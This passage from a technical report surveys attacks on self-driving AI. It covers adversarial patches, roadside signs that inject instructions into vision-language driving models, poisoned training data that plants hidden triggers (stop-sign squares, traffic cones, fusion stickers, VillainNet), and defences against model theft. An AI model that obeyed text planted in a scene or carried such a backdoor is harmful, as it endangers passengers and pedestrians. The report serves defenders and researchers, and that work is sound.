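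The planners had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario. The search still found errors that made them crash, and most scored better than 99% of the results that the real detector, BEVFusion, achieved on recorded scenes. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 384 caused a crash when combined with an average position error of 12 centimetres and an average angle error of about 3 degrees. Following another car was harder to disrupt, and the search had to remove 63 of 473 detections and shift the others by 55 centimetres on average.

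A planner can therefore cause a collision even when the detector scores very well overall. But Sadeghi and colleagues found that these errors were isolated, in that small random changes to them often removed the collision. They wrote the errors directly into the list of objects, whereas an attacker on the street would have to produce almost exactly the same errors at the right moments. The method is more useful to developers looking for weaknesses in a planner than to attackers.

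Even when a car's perception system identifies a harmless object correctly, the car can stop for it because the planner's rules are too cautious. Ziwen Wan and colleagues (2022) looked for cases in which a planner gives way to objects that don't block the car's path, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the lane. They found nine such flaws in the planning software of Apollo and Autoware.

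By contrast, one attack in the taxonomy, by Yang and colleagues, depends on a perception error. A small 3D-printed object by the road causes a LiDAR model to falsely detect a vehicle, and the car stops or changes lanes. A better detector could prevent this, but it would not help with the cardboard boxes.

### Attacks on end-to-end and vision-language models

An attacker can target an end-to-end model by optimising a pattern for its effect on the planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes digital noise and printed patches that push the path towards either driving forward regardless of other vehicles or braking abruptly.

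Patches can also change what a vision-language model recommends. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such driving models in CARLA. A patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model accelerate towards a pedestrian, and another on a billboard was meant to make it turn into a motorway barrier.

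The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of images with a patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. These percentages measure recommendations, not crashes. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 images in a row, or about three to four seconds at the stated half-second interval. In the stop sign example, two seconds was already too long. The attack was black-box but needed about 6,000 queries per patch by the paper's count, or 30,000 if each of the five random variations of a patch needs its own query.

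### Signs that a model reads as instructions

A vision-language model can read text in a scene, so an attacker can give it instructions on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for designing such signs. This is the research behind the UC Santa Cruz announcement mentioned earlier. The researchers had only black-box access to the models, but assumed that the attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model.

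CHAI tests driving with DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign saying "Proceed". When only the sign's colours were changed, DriveLM chose to drive on. CHAI therefore optimises both the sign's wording and its appearance.

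A second language model generates the wording, one short phrase at a time. A program adds each phrase to a set of photographs and checks how often the victim model gives the answer the attacker wants. The second model receives the result and generates another phrase, until the list has about ten.

The program then tests random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour on all the photographs. In the next round, it is more likely to choose the features of the best combinations. For example, if ten phrases each start with a 10% chance of selection and one appears in 12 of the 20 best combinations, its chance rises to about 60%. After several rounds, most of the signs the program tries resemble the best ones so far.

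With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, DriveLM gave the attacker's answer 81.8% of the time on the photographs used for the search. On new photographs, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate on new photographs was 51.3%. But InternVL2.5 gave the same wrong answer 33.1% of the time without a sign, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points.

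Optimising the wording and optimising the colours each raised the success rate. Signs telling GPT-4o to proceed succeeded 84.2% of the time when both were optimised, 66.2% with plain colours, and 58.3% with optimised colours but a phrase chosen at random from the list.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs for a test with a small robotic car. A second robotic car blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop.

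| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the car ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the path | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the command to proceed. They are probably not collision rates, because the researchers describe evaluating photographs from the robotic car's camera. In one case, GPT-4o's output included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

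These results do not show that a sign could take control of a production car. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are general-purpose models that were not trained to drive, and in DriveLM they chose the action. In a Waymo car, the vision-language model only supplies hints, and a separate layer checks the planned path. DriveLM also used still photographs from nuScenes, without LiDAR or a tracker. An attacker would have to find out whether a production car's model reads roadside text at all, and whether the model's output affects the path.

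Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, are not necessarily safer. Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL2.5 because GPT-4o is better at reading text. Developers can't train a model to ignore all text, because a car has to follow a handwritten detour sign or a road worker's instructions.

The strongest 2026 evidence on models that output a driving path directly comes from a closed-loop test. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, earlier versions of the Nvidia model described above. Both models produce a path and a written explanation of it. The attack added random spelling errors, capital letters and scrambled words to the text input while keeping its intended meaning, and did not change the camera images.

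In simulations of 50 recorded scenes, the attack succeeded in 72% of runs on Alpamayo 1 and 48% on Alpamayo 1.5. A run counted as a success if the car strayed farther from the recorded route than it had with clean text, by more than a set margin and for a sustained period. A crash was not required, but successful attacks often led to new collisions or made the car leave the road or its lane. The researchers subtracted the deviation in the clean run, but this does not remove chance differences between two runs of the same scene. Comparing two clean runs would show how large those differences are.

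The attacker in this study needs access to the text the model receives, for example through a faulty voice interface, so the results do not apply to words on a road sign. The models largely ignored malicious instructions in clean text. This differs from CHAI's result, but the two studies used different models and delivered the text in different ways.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found only a weak link between changes in the written explanation and changes in the path. The path could shift a long way while the explanation stayed nearly the same, so a person or program that checks only the explanation could miss a dangerous manoeuvre.

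## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

The attacks described so far exploit errors that a finished model already makes. An attacker who can influence training can add an error of their choosing. Data and training are expensive, so developers save money by using material that other people produced, which gives attackers opportunities to do this.

### Where outsiders can reach the training data

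Labelling is expensive, so developers have good reason to pay a specialist firm to do it. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common among developers of self-driving cars, but cites only a market report and names no company. A dishonest employee of such a firm could mislabel a few images among many thousands.

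Public datasets also save the cost of recording, but someone who contributes images or controls the download could alter the data. There is little evidence that public datasets influence the models in production cars. Bosch used one for its sign classifier, but only in a research experiment.

A developer can also start from a pretrained model and retrain it on a smaller amount of its own data. The supplier, or someone who swapped the file, could have corrupted the model before the developer received it. Known suppliers, such as Nvidia with Alpamayo or Google with the Gemini model that Waymo used, are safer sources than anonymous uploaders because they have reputations to lose.

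The use of data from customers' cars, as at Rivian, is the best documented of the four. An outsider needs only a car and a road to influence this data.

### How a model learns a hidden rule

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures of stop signs. An attacker adds a yellow square to 20 of them and labels those 20 "speed limit". A model that ignores the square gets all 20 wrong, so training pushes it towards labelling stop signs "speed limit" only when they have a yellow square, which matches all 1,000 labels.

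In general, training minimises

sum over clean images of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + sum over poisoned images of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*′)

where *x*′ is an image with the trigger and *y*′ is the attacker's wrong label. The model can make both sums small at once, because clean images don't contain the trigger. For the same reason, an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the backdoor. Mislabelling images at random would make the model worse on ordinary images too, and the developer would probably notice.

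A trigger is easier to design than an adversarial patch, because the attacker doesn't need the model or a copy of it. Almost any pattern works, since the model learns to respond to it.

### BadNets and the yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated a hidden-trigger attack on a detector that sorts US road signs into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. They added one of three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note, to training pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs.

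| Trigger | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the corrupted models would pass validation, because their average accuracy is close to that of the honest model. This may not hold for the bomb trigger, where accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell by 12 percentage points (last column). A developer might notice that drop when checking each class separately. But in this experiment the attacker trains the model for the customer, who may have no honest version for comparison.

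The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The model labelled it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was tested on only one photograph and not while driving.

The backdoor partly survived when researchers retrained a corrupted model for US signs to recognise Swedish ones. The trigger lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for an uncorrupted model. The researchers retrained only the last layers and left the layer with the trigger-detecting neurons unchanged, so retraining the whole network might have weakened the backdoor further.

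Replacing a shared model with a tampered one would have been easy at the time. On the leading site for pretrained models, Gu and colleagues found 22 models without a checksum, a code that lets users verify that a file is unaltered. Another model's checksum didn't match its file, and none of the 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

### Traffic cones that change the lane

Han and colleagues assumed an attacker with less control, who can add a few poisoned images to the training set but doesn't run the training or know which type of lane detection model the developer will use.

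The trigger was a pair of traffic cones near the lane boundary, one upright and one lying on its side. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers found none arranged this way in common driving datasets. A trigger that often appeared by chance would soon reveal the backdoor.

The researchers poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public lane dataset, and trained four models on the altered data. They then measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction each model predicted when the cones that served as the trigger were in view.

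| Poisoned images | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2° | 0.9° | 0.8° | 3.1° |
| 20 | 22.3° | 24.6° | 15.8° | 23.4° |
| 100 | 24.6° | 25.4° | 20.8° | 24.6° |

Twenty poisoned images, or 0.55% of the training set, were enough to cause steering errors of about 20 degrees. An error that size puts a car about 3.4 metres to the side after it travels 10 metres, roughly the width of a lane. Using five times as many poisoned images increased the error by at most 5 degrees. When the cones were absent, the corrupted models were about as accurate as models trained on clean data.

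A careful reviewer could spot the wrong labels, so the researchers developed a second version in which the labels look correct. It exploits the way developers usually shrink images before training. At full size, a poisoned image shows an ordinary right-hand bend, correctly labelled. When shrunk, it shows a left-hand bend with the cones but is still labelled as a right-hand bend. This version produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees.

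Han and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors with a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right bend for a left one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This shows that real cones can trigger the backdoor and that the resulting error can affect the steering. The researchers present the road tests as examples, without success rates, so we can't tell how reliably the attack works outside the dataset.

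A fixed arrangement of cones looks different from each position on the road, so in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made their trigger from shapeless marks that resemble mud on the road or the lens. They reported success rates 25.15% higher on average than other attacks. A likely drawback for the attacker is that real mud could also set off the backdoor and expose it during testing.

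### A sticker that survives sensor fusion

A trigger for a LiDAR detector has to be large enough for the scanner's widely spaced points to capture it. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe earlier attacks that put a cargo bag more than a metre long or an exercise ball on a car's roof. A camera can detect a small sticker, but the researchers found that ordinary sticker triggers were much less effective when the camera was combined with LiDAR.

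Many fusion models use the camera's information only where a LiDAR point lands. A sticker might cover 1,600 pixels in the image but receive only 30 points, so the model uses information from about 30 places on it. In the next scan, the points land elsewhere on the sticker. If the sticker has a detailed pattern, the model gets different parts of the pattern each time and can't learn a stable link between the sticker and the wrong label.

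BadFusion places a sticker of one plain colour where the most LiDAR points land on the vehicle, so the model gets the same colour from every point that lands on it. The attacker doesn't need LiDAR data to place the sticker, because a separate model predicts the densest area from the camera image.

Chaturvedi and colleagues tried to make the fusion model shrink the box around the stickered vehicle or miss the vehicle altogether. Their attacker poisons a small part of the training data without knowing the model's design. They report a much higher success rate than earlier camera triggers achieved. The experiment shows that a second sensor can weaken a backdoor by accident, but an attacker who understands the general method of fusion can get around this.

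### VillainNet

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACM CCS security conference, describes a backdoor hidden in SuperNets, which are large networks that can contain up to 10¹⁹ smaller subnetworks with shared weights. In principle, a car could use a slow but accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. The backdoor works only when the model runs in certain configurations.

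Because the subnetworks share weights, ordinary poisoning spreads to all of them. In one test, the trigger worked 99.7% of the time on average across 1,000 subnetworks, so a developer who tested any one of them could have found the backdoor. VillainNet confines the backdoor by minimising, on images with the trigger,

δ × *L*(random subnetwork, correct label) + *p* × *L*(target subnetwork, wrong label)

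where δ measures how much the random subnetwork differs from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* sets the weight of the attack. Subnetworks that differ most from the target therefore have the strongest incentive to ignore the trigger.

The researchers report a success rate of about 99%. This is close to the 98% average across their 12 tests on the everyday images of CIFAR-10. The 12 tests on German traffic signs averaged 94%, with rates from 75.0% to 99.6%.

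They also report that detecting the backdoor takes 66 times as much effort as usual. To estimate this, they sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each of 12 poisoned models and counted those in which the trigger clearly worked. In one model it worked in only 4, so a defender picking subnetworks at random would have to test about 250 to find one. The average over the 12 models is 66 tests, but a few difficult models raise it, and half needed fewer than 30.

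These counts assume the defender already knows the trigger, which makes detection look easier than it would be. But a developer doesn't have to pick subnetworks at random. If the car's software switches between only ten, the developer can test those ten, because a backdoor in any other subnetwork would never take effect.

The attacker needs to know the SuperNet's architecture and how the car chooses a subnetwork, and needs control over the training process, because mislabelled images alone would not confine the backdoor. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish a corrupted pretrained SuperNet, work for the developer or infect the developer's training servers with malware. They argue that developers share pretrained SuperNets because training one often takes more than 1,000 processor-hours. At the 3 euros an hour assumed earlier, 1,000 hours would cost only about 3,000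 euros, so a carmaker would have little reason to rely on an outsider's model unless its own network were far larger.

Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, claims much more than these results support. It says that attackers would gain control of the vehicle and could hold passengers hostage, but the experiments tested image classifiers, not a car or a driving simulator. It also claims that the weakness can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, although the attack works only on SuperNets.

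### Could one car poison a fleet's data?

A single car owner supplies a tiny share of a fleet's recordings, but developers search for rare events and give them extra weight in training, which can increase an attacker's influence. Suppose a developer trains on 10 million clips and an attacker stages 20 of them, or 0.0002% of the total. If the developer collects 2,000 clips of unusual cone arrangements, including the attacker's 20, and gives this set 5% of the training weight, the attacker's clips make up 1% of the set and receive 0.05% of the training weight.

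With the numbers assumed in this example, selection makes the clips 250 times as influential. Their share is still only about a tenth of the 0.55% that worked in the lane experiment. Han and colleagues didn't vary the size of the dataset, so it is unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. If 20 examples are enough in a dataset of any size, one owner could supply them.

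Labels are a bigger obstacle, because an owner can place cones beside a road, but the developer decides how to label the recording. If the developer labels the lane correctly, the clip teaches the model to ignore the cones. The version of the attack with correct-looking labels doesn't solve this, because it requires altering the image file, which an attacker can't do just by staging a scene.

End-to-end models are more exposed because they learn partly by imitating drivers. An owner who swerves whenever two cones stand in a certain position supplies both the trigger and the wrong response. The developer might discard the clips as bad driving, or training in simulation might correct the behaviour. None of the experiments described here planted a backdoor through a carmaker's fleet.

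Some research shows that driving behaviour can serve as a trigger. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, poisoned the training data of five driving models so that a coordinated movement of nearby vehicles set off an unsafe action. With simple poisoning, the backdoor often activated when it shouldn't have, so they added examples of similar movements that should not set it off. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, poisoned operational data to plant a backdoor in a low-level controller. A driving manoeuvre or a patch on the road can activate this backdoor. Attackers could perform such manoeuvres in ordinary cars, but they would still have to get the poisoned data into training.

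Federated learning could give attackers another way to corrupt a model. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) discusses this method for connected cars. Each car trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of recordings, so the developer can't inspect the images or labels behind a change. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that a compromised car could spread a backdoor to a shared SuperNet this way, but they call this a hypothesis and know of no documented cases.

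## Protecting models and data from theft

A defence discourages a thief if it makes the model harder or more expensive to take, makes the copy less valuable, or raises the expected penalty. Which of these matters depends on the thief. The risk of a lawsuit may deter a reseller, but not someone who copies a detector in private to learn how to deceive it.

### Limiting queries and spotting suspicious ones

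The owner of an online detector can cap the number of queries per customer. At 1,000 a day, the attack by Li and colleagues would take ten days, and the 8 million queries that Sanyal and colleagues allowed for theirs would take 22 years. A cap therefore stops attackers who have only artificial images, but only delays those with a good collection of street photographs. It also hinders honest customers. A carmaker would need 36 days to test the detector on one hour of video at ten images a second.

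The owner can also look for customers whose queries resemble an attack. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, start from the observation that the distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks make new images by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, so the same few distances keep recurring. Their method, also called PRADA, checks each customer's queries as follows:

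1. The model classifies the new image, for example as a stop sign.
2. PRADA compares the image, pixel by pixel, with stop sign images it has stored from the same customer, and records the distance to the nearest one.
3. It stores the new image as well if that distance is large enough.
4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other distributions.
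5. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

In tests on a classifier of German traffic signs, PRADA caught three of four attacks without a false alarm at a threshold of 0.87. It missed the fourth, which altered images so strongly that the distances between queries looked natural. With the threshold raised to 0.94, PRADA caught that attack too, after 440 queries. The first 430 were genuine photographs, so it needed only about ten artificial images to detect the attack.

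Detecting model theft early makes the copy less useful to the attacker. Before the attacker sent artificial queries, deceptive images made using the copy had a 16.9% success rate at making the original model misread a sign as the one the attacker chose. The rate rose to 84.8% after about 110,000 uninterrupted queries.

The higher threshold works poorly for the kind of images a carmaker would submit when testing a detector. Juuti and colleagues simulated an honest customer who submits series of 30 photographs of one sign, taken as a car approaches it. Images within a series are very similar and images from different series are not, so the distances between images don't follow a bell curve. At 0.94, this customer set off many false alarms, which the researchers left out of the 0.1% false alarm rate they report for that threshold. They accept that PRADA may not be usable everywhere.

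An attacker who knows the method can add dummy queries that make the distances look normal. In simulations on the traffic sign classifier, the attacker needed three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. One attack grew from 6,680 queries to 26,666. At an assumed price of 1 euro per 1,000 queries, the attacker would pay only 20 euros more, but with a cap of 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take 27 days instead of seven. The simulations used suitable distances without creating images to match, and simple ways of creating such images failed, so a real attack would probably need more queries.

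PRADA also has trouble with attacks that don't alter images step by step. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) sent 300,000 artificial images to a classifier of handwritten digits, and PRADA detected none. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PRADA against an attacker who used ordinary photographs from another dataset. With the threshold set to let 95% of honest queries through, PRADA also let through 95.5% of the attacker's. The paper's own detector let through 0.03% of the attacker's queries.

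For each class, D-ADD compares the features that the model computes from a customer's last few queries, typically 16 or 32, with those from its training data. If the two differ too much, it returns a random answer. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a stolen copy from 87.1% to 12.4%, hardly better than guessing, while the original model stayed at 94.3% for honest users. The check adds less than 5 milliseconds per query.

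The attacker can try to hide unsuitable images among suitable ones. With 5,000 images from the victim's own dataset mixed in, the copy was 27.5% accurate with D-ADD and 89.4% without it. Mei and colleagues count this as a success because the 5,000 suitable images alone would have given 70.5%, but an attacker can still reach 70.5% by leaving out the other images. They also acknowledge that attackers can spread queries over many accounts, although they expect this to take thousands.

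Their defence assumes that an attacker's images resemble the training data less than a customer's do. They argue that someone with enough suitable images has no need to steal the model. But that person would still have to pay for labels, which Li and colleagues' attacker gets from the victim model. That attacker sends street photographs, as an honest carmaker would, so both methods could easily miss the attack. Neither team tested its method on an object detector.

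Bosch's marketplace listing for AIShield advertises real-time prevention "in the cloud and on devices", and Lekkala and colleagues write that the product chooses a defence from 14 validated techniques. These are a vendor's claims, and neither document gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The listing includes extraction tests for image classifiers and several kinds of text and data models, but does not mention object detectors.

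### What coarser answers cost

An owner can also reveal less in each answer, for example by rounding the scores or returning only the highest ones. Yuan and colleagues measured how accurate their copies were under both restrictions.

| Victim's task | Full scores | Rounded scores | Highest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
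| Handwritten digits | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Japanese characters | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding made almost no difference. The copies of the digit classifier even improved under both restrictions, so differences of a few points are probably due to chance.

Returning no scores at all is a stronger measure. Sanyal and colleagues' copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.5% accurate when they saw only the top class, and 91.2% when they saw all the scores and used more queries. In the traffic sign tests by Juuti and colleagues, scores raised the copy's agreement with the original by at most three percentage points. Scores helped more when the copy was used to make images that the original would misclassify as a sign chosen by the attacker, which worked in 35% of cases with scores and 25% without. Attempts to cause any wrong answer succeeded more than 90% of the time with or without scores.

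Li and colleagues' attack on object detectors would lose little, because it uses the victim's scores only to discard doubtful detections.

Honest customers can lose much more when a supplier limits a detector's output. Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian in the dark a score of 0.35. A carmaker that receives the score can set a low threshold for pedestrians and check the detection against LiDAR. If the supplier returns only detections above 0.5, without scores, the carmaker can't recover the missing pedestrian from the data.

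Defences that add deliberate errors are worse still. Li and colleagues suggest randomly lowering some high scores so that an attacker discards correct detections, but admit that this could affect ordinary users. If the supplier lowers the scores of 5% of pedestrians, a customer using a normal threshold will miss those pedestrians too. That may be tolerable in a service that sorts photographs, but not in one that supplies a car. D-ADD's random answers carry a similar risk, because a carmaker whose test set off a false alarm would receive them and conclude that the detector was broken. Suspending the account and telling the customer why would be safer.

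The restriction does not affect driving if it applies only to what leaves the car. The planner can still use the full scores while the display shows a simplified picture.

### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark is an unusual behaviour that the owner plants in a model to identify copies of it. Technically, it is a backdoor with a harmless purpose. A fingerprint also identifies copies, but it uses peculiarities the model already has. These methods can help prove copying but don't prevent it.

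The owner checks a suspect model by sending it test inputs and measuring how closely its answers match those expected of a copy. *LiteGuard* (2026) gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 and averages them. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 average 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.5 the owner would conclude that the model is a copy. *ComMark* (2025), whose tests include a traffic sign classifier, counts how often the suspect gives the planted answer.

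Li and colleagues claim that watermarks and fingerprints are ineffective against their attack because their copies learn too little about the victim model's decision boundary, but they report no test of this. *T2S* (2026) also reports that watermarks often disappear during extraction, because the copy mainly learns the victim's ordinary task. It presents a training method that preserves watermarks better in classifiers.

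Later work on object detectors contradicts the claim about watermarks, at least in its general form. Koda and Morikawa (2024), in *Bounding-box Watermarking*, hide the mark in the boxes, which any copy of a detector has to learn. The owner picks a group of similar-looking objects and returns slightly enlarged boxes for them. A model trained on these answers learns to enlarge the same boxes. The owner then compares the suspect's boxes with the original's and calculates

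*S* = average disagreement on marked objects / average disagreement on other objects

where the disagreement for one object can be 1 − IoU. An independent model disagrees about equally on both groups, so *S* is close to 1. If the averages are 0.12 and 0.06, *S* is 2, which points to a copy.

Koda and Morikawa tested the method on everyday objects, traffic signs and pedestrians, and identified the copies with 100% accuracy in many settings. In one case, enlarging 2% of the boxes by 5% was enough. Their attacker used images from the same dataset as the owner, while Li and colleagues' attacker used a different collection, added pictures from the web and corrected some labels. Those corrections would not shrink an enlarged box, so the watermark would probably survive, but only a direct test could confirm this.

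The mark can also cause distance errors for honest customers, because some systems estimate a pedestrian's distance from the height of the bounding box. A box that is 5% too tall makes a pedestrian at 20 metres appear to be at 19.

Li and colleagues' claim remains untested for fingerprints. *UniReFP* (2026) describes fingerprinting of object detectors as largely unexplored. It adds that existing checks fail if the thief adapts the model to a different task, because the model's outputs then have a different form.

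A positive result is not conclusive either. *FIT-Print* (2025) explains that a dishonest company can make a false watermark or fingerprint that appears to match someone else's independently developed model. An owner would have a stronger case if they had deposited the test inputs and expected answers with a third party before the dispute.

The owner must also be able to query the suspect model. Koda and Morikawa assume that the thief offers the copy online. Watermarks therefore raise the expected penalty for a reseller, but not for an attacker who keeps the copy on a private computer.

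### Protecting the model inside the car

Query limits don't help against someone with physical access to the car's computer. Secure boot makes it harder for them to run unauthorised software on it. A small program fixed in the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before starting it, and each program then checks the next in the same way. This prevents an attacker from simply starting the computer with software that copies the weights. But secure boot doesn't hide any data, and a flaw in properly signed software can still let an attacker in after the computer has started. The voltage glitch used on Tesla's computer defeated the signature check itself.

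Encryption protects the weights during download and in storage, so an attacker who removes the storage chip gets an unreadable file. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model at a useful speed, so the key has to be somewhere in the car. On Tesla's computer, the key was the weak point. Giving every car its own key would not solve this, because all cars with the same software have the same weights and a thief needs to get them from only one car.

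Protected execution keeps the key and the decrypted weights in an isolated part of the hardware that other software can't read, even with root access. For a driving model, the isolated part has to include the processor that runs the neural network. If it includes only the main processor, the weights are exposed when they move from one processor to the other. Even good isolation leaves the inputs and outputs accessible, so an attacker who controls the rest of the computer could still query the model at full speed. The chip also still gives off the electromagnetic signals that researchers used to recover the weights of single layers.

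No carmaker appears to have published how much protected execution slows its driving model. A computer that processes 36 images a second has about 28 milliseconds for each one. A 10% slowdown would add 2.8 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 centimetres. That delay is harmless, but a computer that already needs the full 28 milliseconds would have to skip images or run a smaller model. Secure boot adds time only when the computer starts.

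These measures make theft harder mainly for the first attacker, because others can easily repeat an attack once it is published. A design that keeps the key out of all readable memory is therefore more useful to the carmaker than several obstacles that an attacker has to overcome only once.

### Limiting what one employee can take

The simplest way to reduce insider theft is to give fewer people access. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal, the 2,700 people who could open Apple's project databases would include two or three of them on average, while a group of 100 would probably include none. But some jobs need broad access, as Weibao Wang's work on labelling software did. A company can let these employees work with the data on its own servers but block downloads.

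Logs make thieves more likely to be caught if someone reads them in time. Apple found Wang's downloads only after he had left. An automatic alert for large transfers would need a low threshold, because one set at 100 GB a day would catch the theft of a recording archive but miss a 24 GB file of weights. Limiting the total data that leaves the secure network works better. At 1 GB a day, those weights would take 24 days to copy out. A thief could still use a phone to photograph a circuit diagram on a screen, but not billions of weights.

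A company can lower the value of what one person can take by keeping the weights, training code, recordings and labels in separate systems with separate permissions. An engineer who takes only the weights then gets a model that is hard to adapt to another car. The company can also require two people to approve any export of weights, so a thief has to find an accomplice, who may report the plan. Both measures slow honest work, so they make most sense for finished models and selected recordings of rare events.

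### What the law protects

The law affects the thief's expected penalty, and it differs more between kinds of asset than between the three largest markets.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, plus criminal law | Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, applied through national law | Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, plus criminal law |
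| Copyright in weights | Unsettled; needs a human author | Unsettled; needs an author's own intellectual creation | Unsettled; needs an original human contribution |
| Datasets | Copyright only in an original selection or arrangement | The same, plus a 15-year database right in some cases | Copyright as in the US, plus a ban on taking data by improper means |

Trade secret law is the best fit for model weights and private recordings. In the US, the EU and China, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Access limits and logs therefore serve as evidence in court as well as making theft harder. For wilful theft, a US court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages, and a Chinese court can set damages at up to five times the normal amount in serious cases. The EU directive requires compensation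 but not a multiple of it.

Copyright clearly covers the source code of a driving system. It is less clear whether it covers the model's weights, because training sets them automatically and nobody chooses the individual numbers. China has gone furthest in protecting weights under other laws. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court used the general rule against unfair competition to protect the structure and parameters of Douyin's model in a dispute over an app effect that turns faces into cartoons.

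The US Supreme Court decided in *Feist* (1991) that the effort of collecting facts does not create copyright. The EU's database right does reward investment in a dataset, but only for makers based in the EU. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the right doesn't cover data obtained from or generated by connected products. That would exclude much of what customers' cars record. It is less clear whether the right still covers a dataset to which a company has added millions of checked labels.

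### Why a copy made from answers is harder to challenge

If an employee copies files, the owner can show access logs, identical files and a broken confidentiality agreement. Copying through queries is harder to prove because the copy has different weights, may have a different architecture and contains none of the owner's code. Similar behaviour isn't enough to show copyright infringement, since copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does. The similarity may also have an innocent explanation.

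Trade secret law is also harder to use against model theft because the United States, the EU and China all allow people to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully. A thief who copies a model by querying a public service can argue that this is reverse engineering, since they saw only the answers the owner sold and never the secret weights. Someone who decrypts the weights in their own car could try the same defence, but might break separate rules against bypassing copy protection.

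In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The case concerned a database, but the same reasoning could apply to copying a model through thousands of queries.

A contract gives the owner a more direct claim. Koda and Morikawa point out that some providers, including OpenAI, prohibit customers from using answers to train competing models. The owner then has to prove only that a customer broke this term, and query logs and a watermark in the suspect model would be good evidence. But a contract binds only the customer who accepted it. If the attacker used false names, or passed the copy to a company in another country, the owner may have a strong claim but be unable to find the customer who broke the contract.

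## Detecting and resisting deception and tampering

An attacker can design a deceptive pattern using a free substitute model, so protecting the car's own model from theft does not prevent this kind of attack. Developers also need defences that work when a deceptive sign is already in front of the car, and checks that find a backdoor before the model is installed. Many defences that look strong fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around them.

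### Training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training adds deceptive inputs to the training data, with their correct labels. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over the training images of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)]

Here *x* is an image, *y* the correct answer, and *S* the set of changes an attacker could make, such as every pattern that fits on a sticker of a certain size. Taking the maximum means attacking the current model by finding the change δ that causes the largest loss. Training then adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm.

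Suppose one version of a model has a loss of 0.2 on a clean stop sign and 3.0 with the worst sticker, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first version. Adversarial training would select the second because its loss with the worst sticker is lower, even though it is slightly worse on clean signs.

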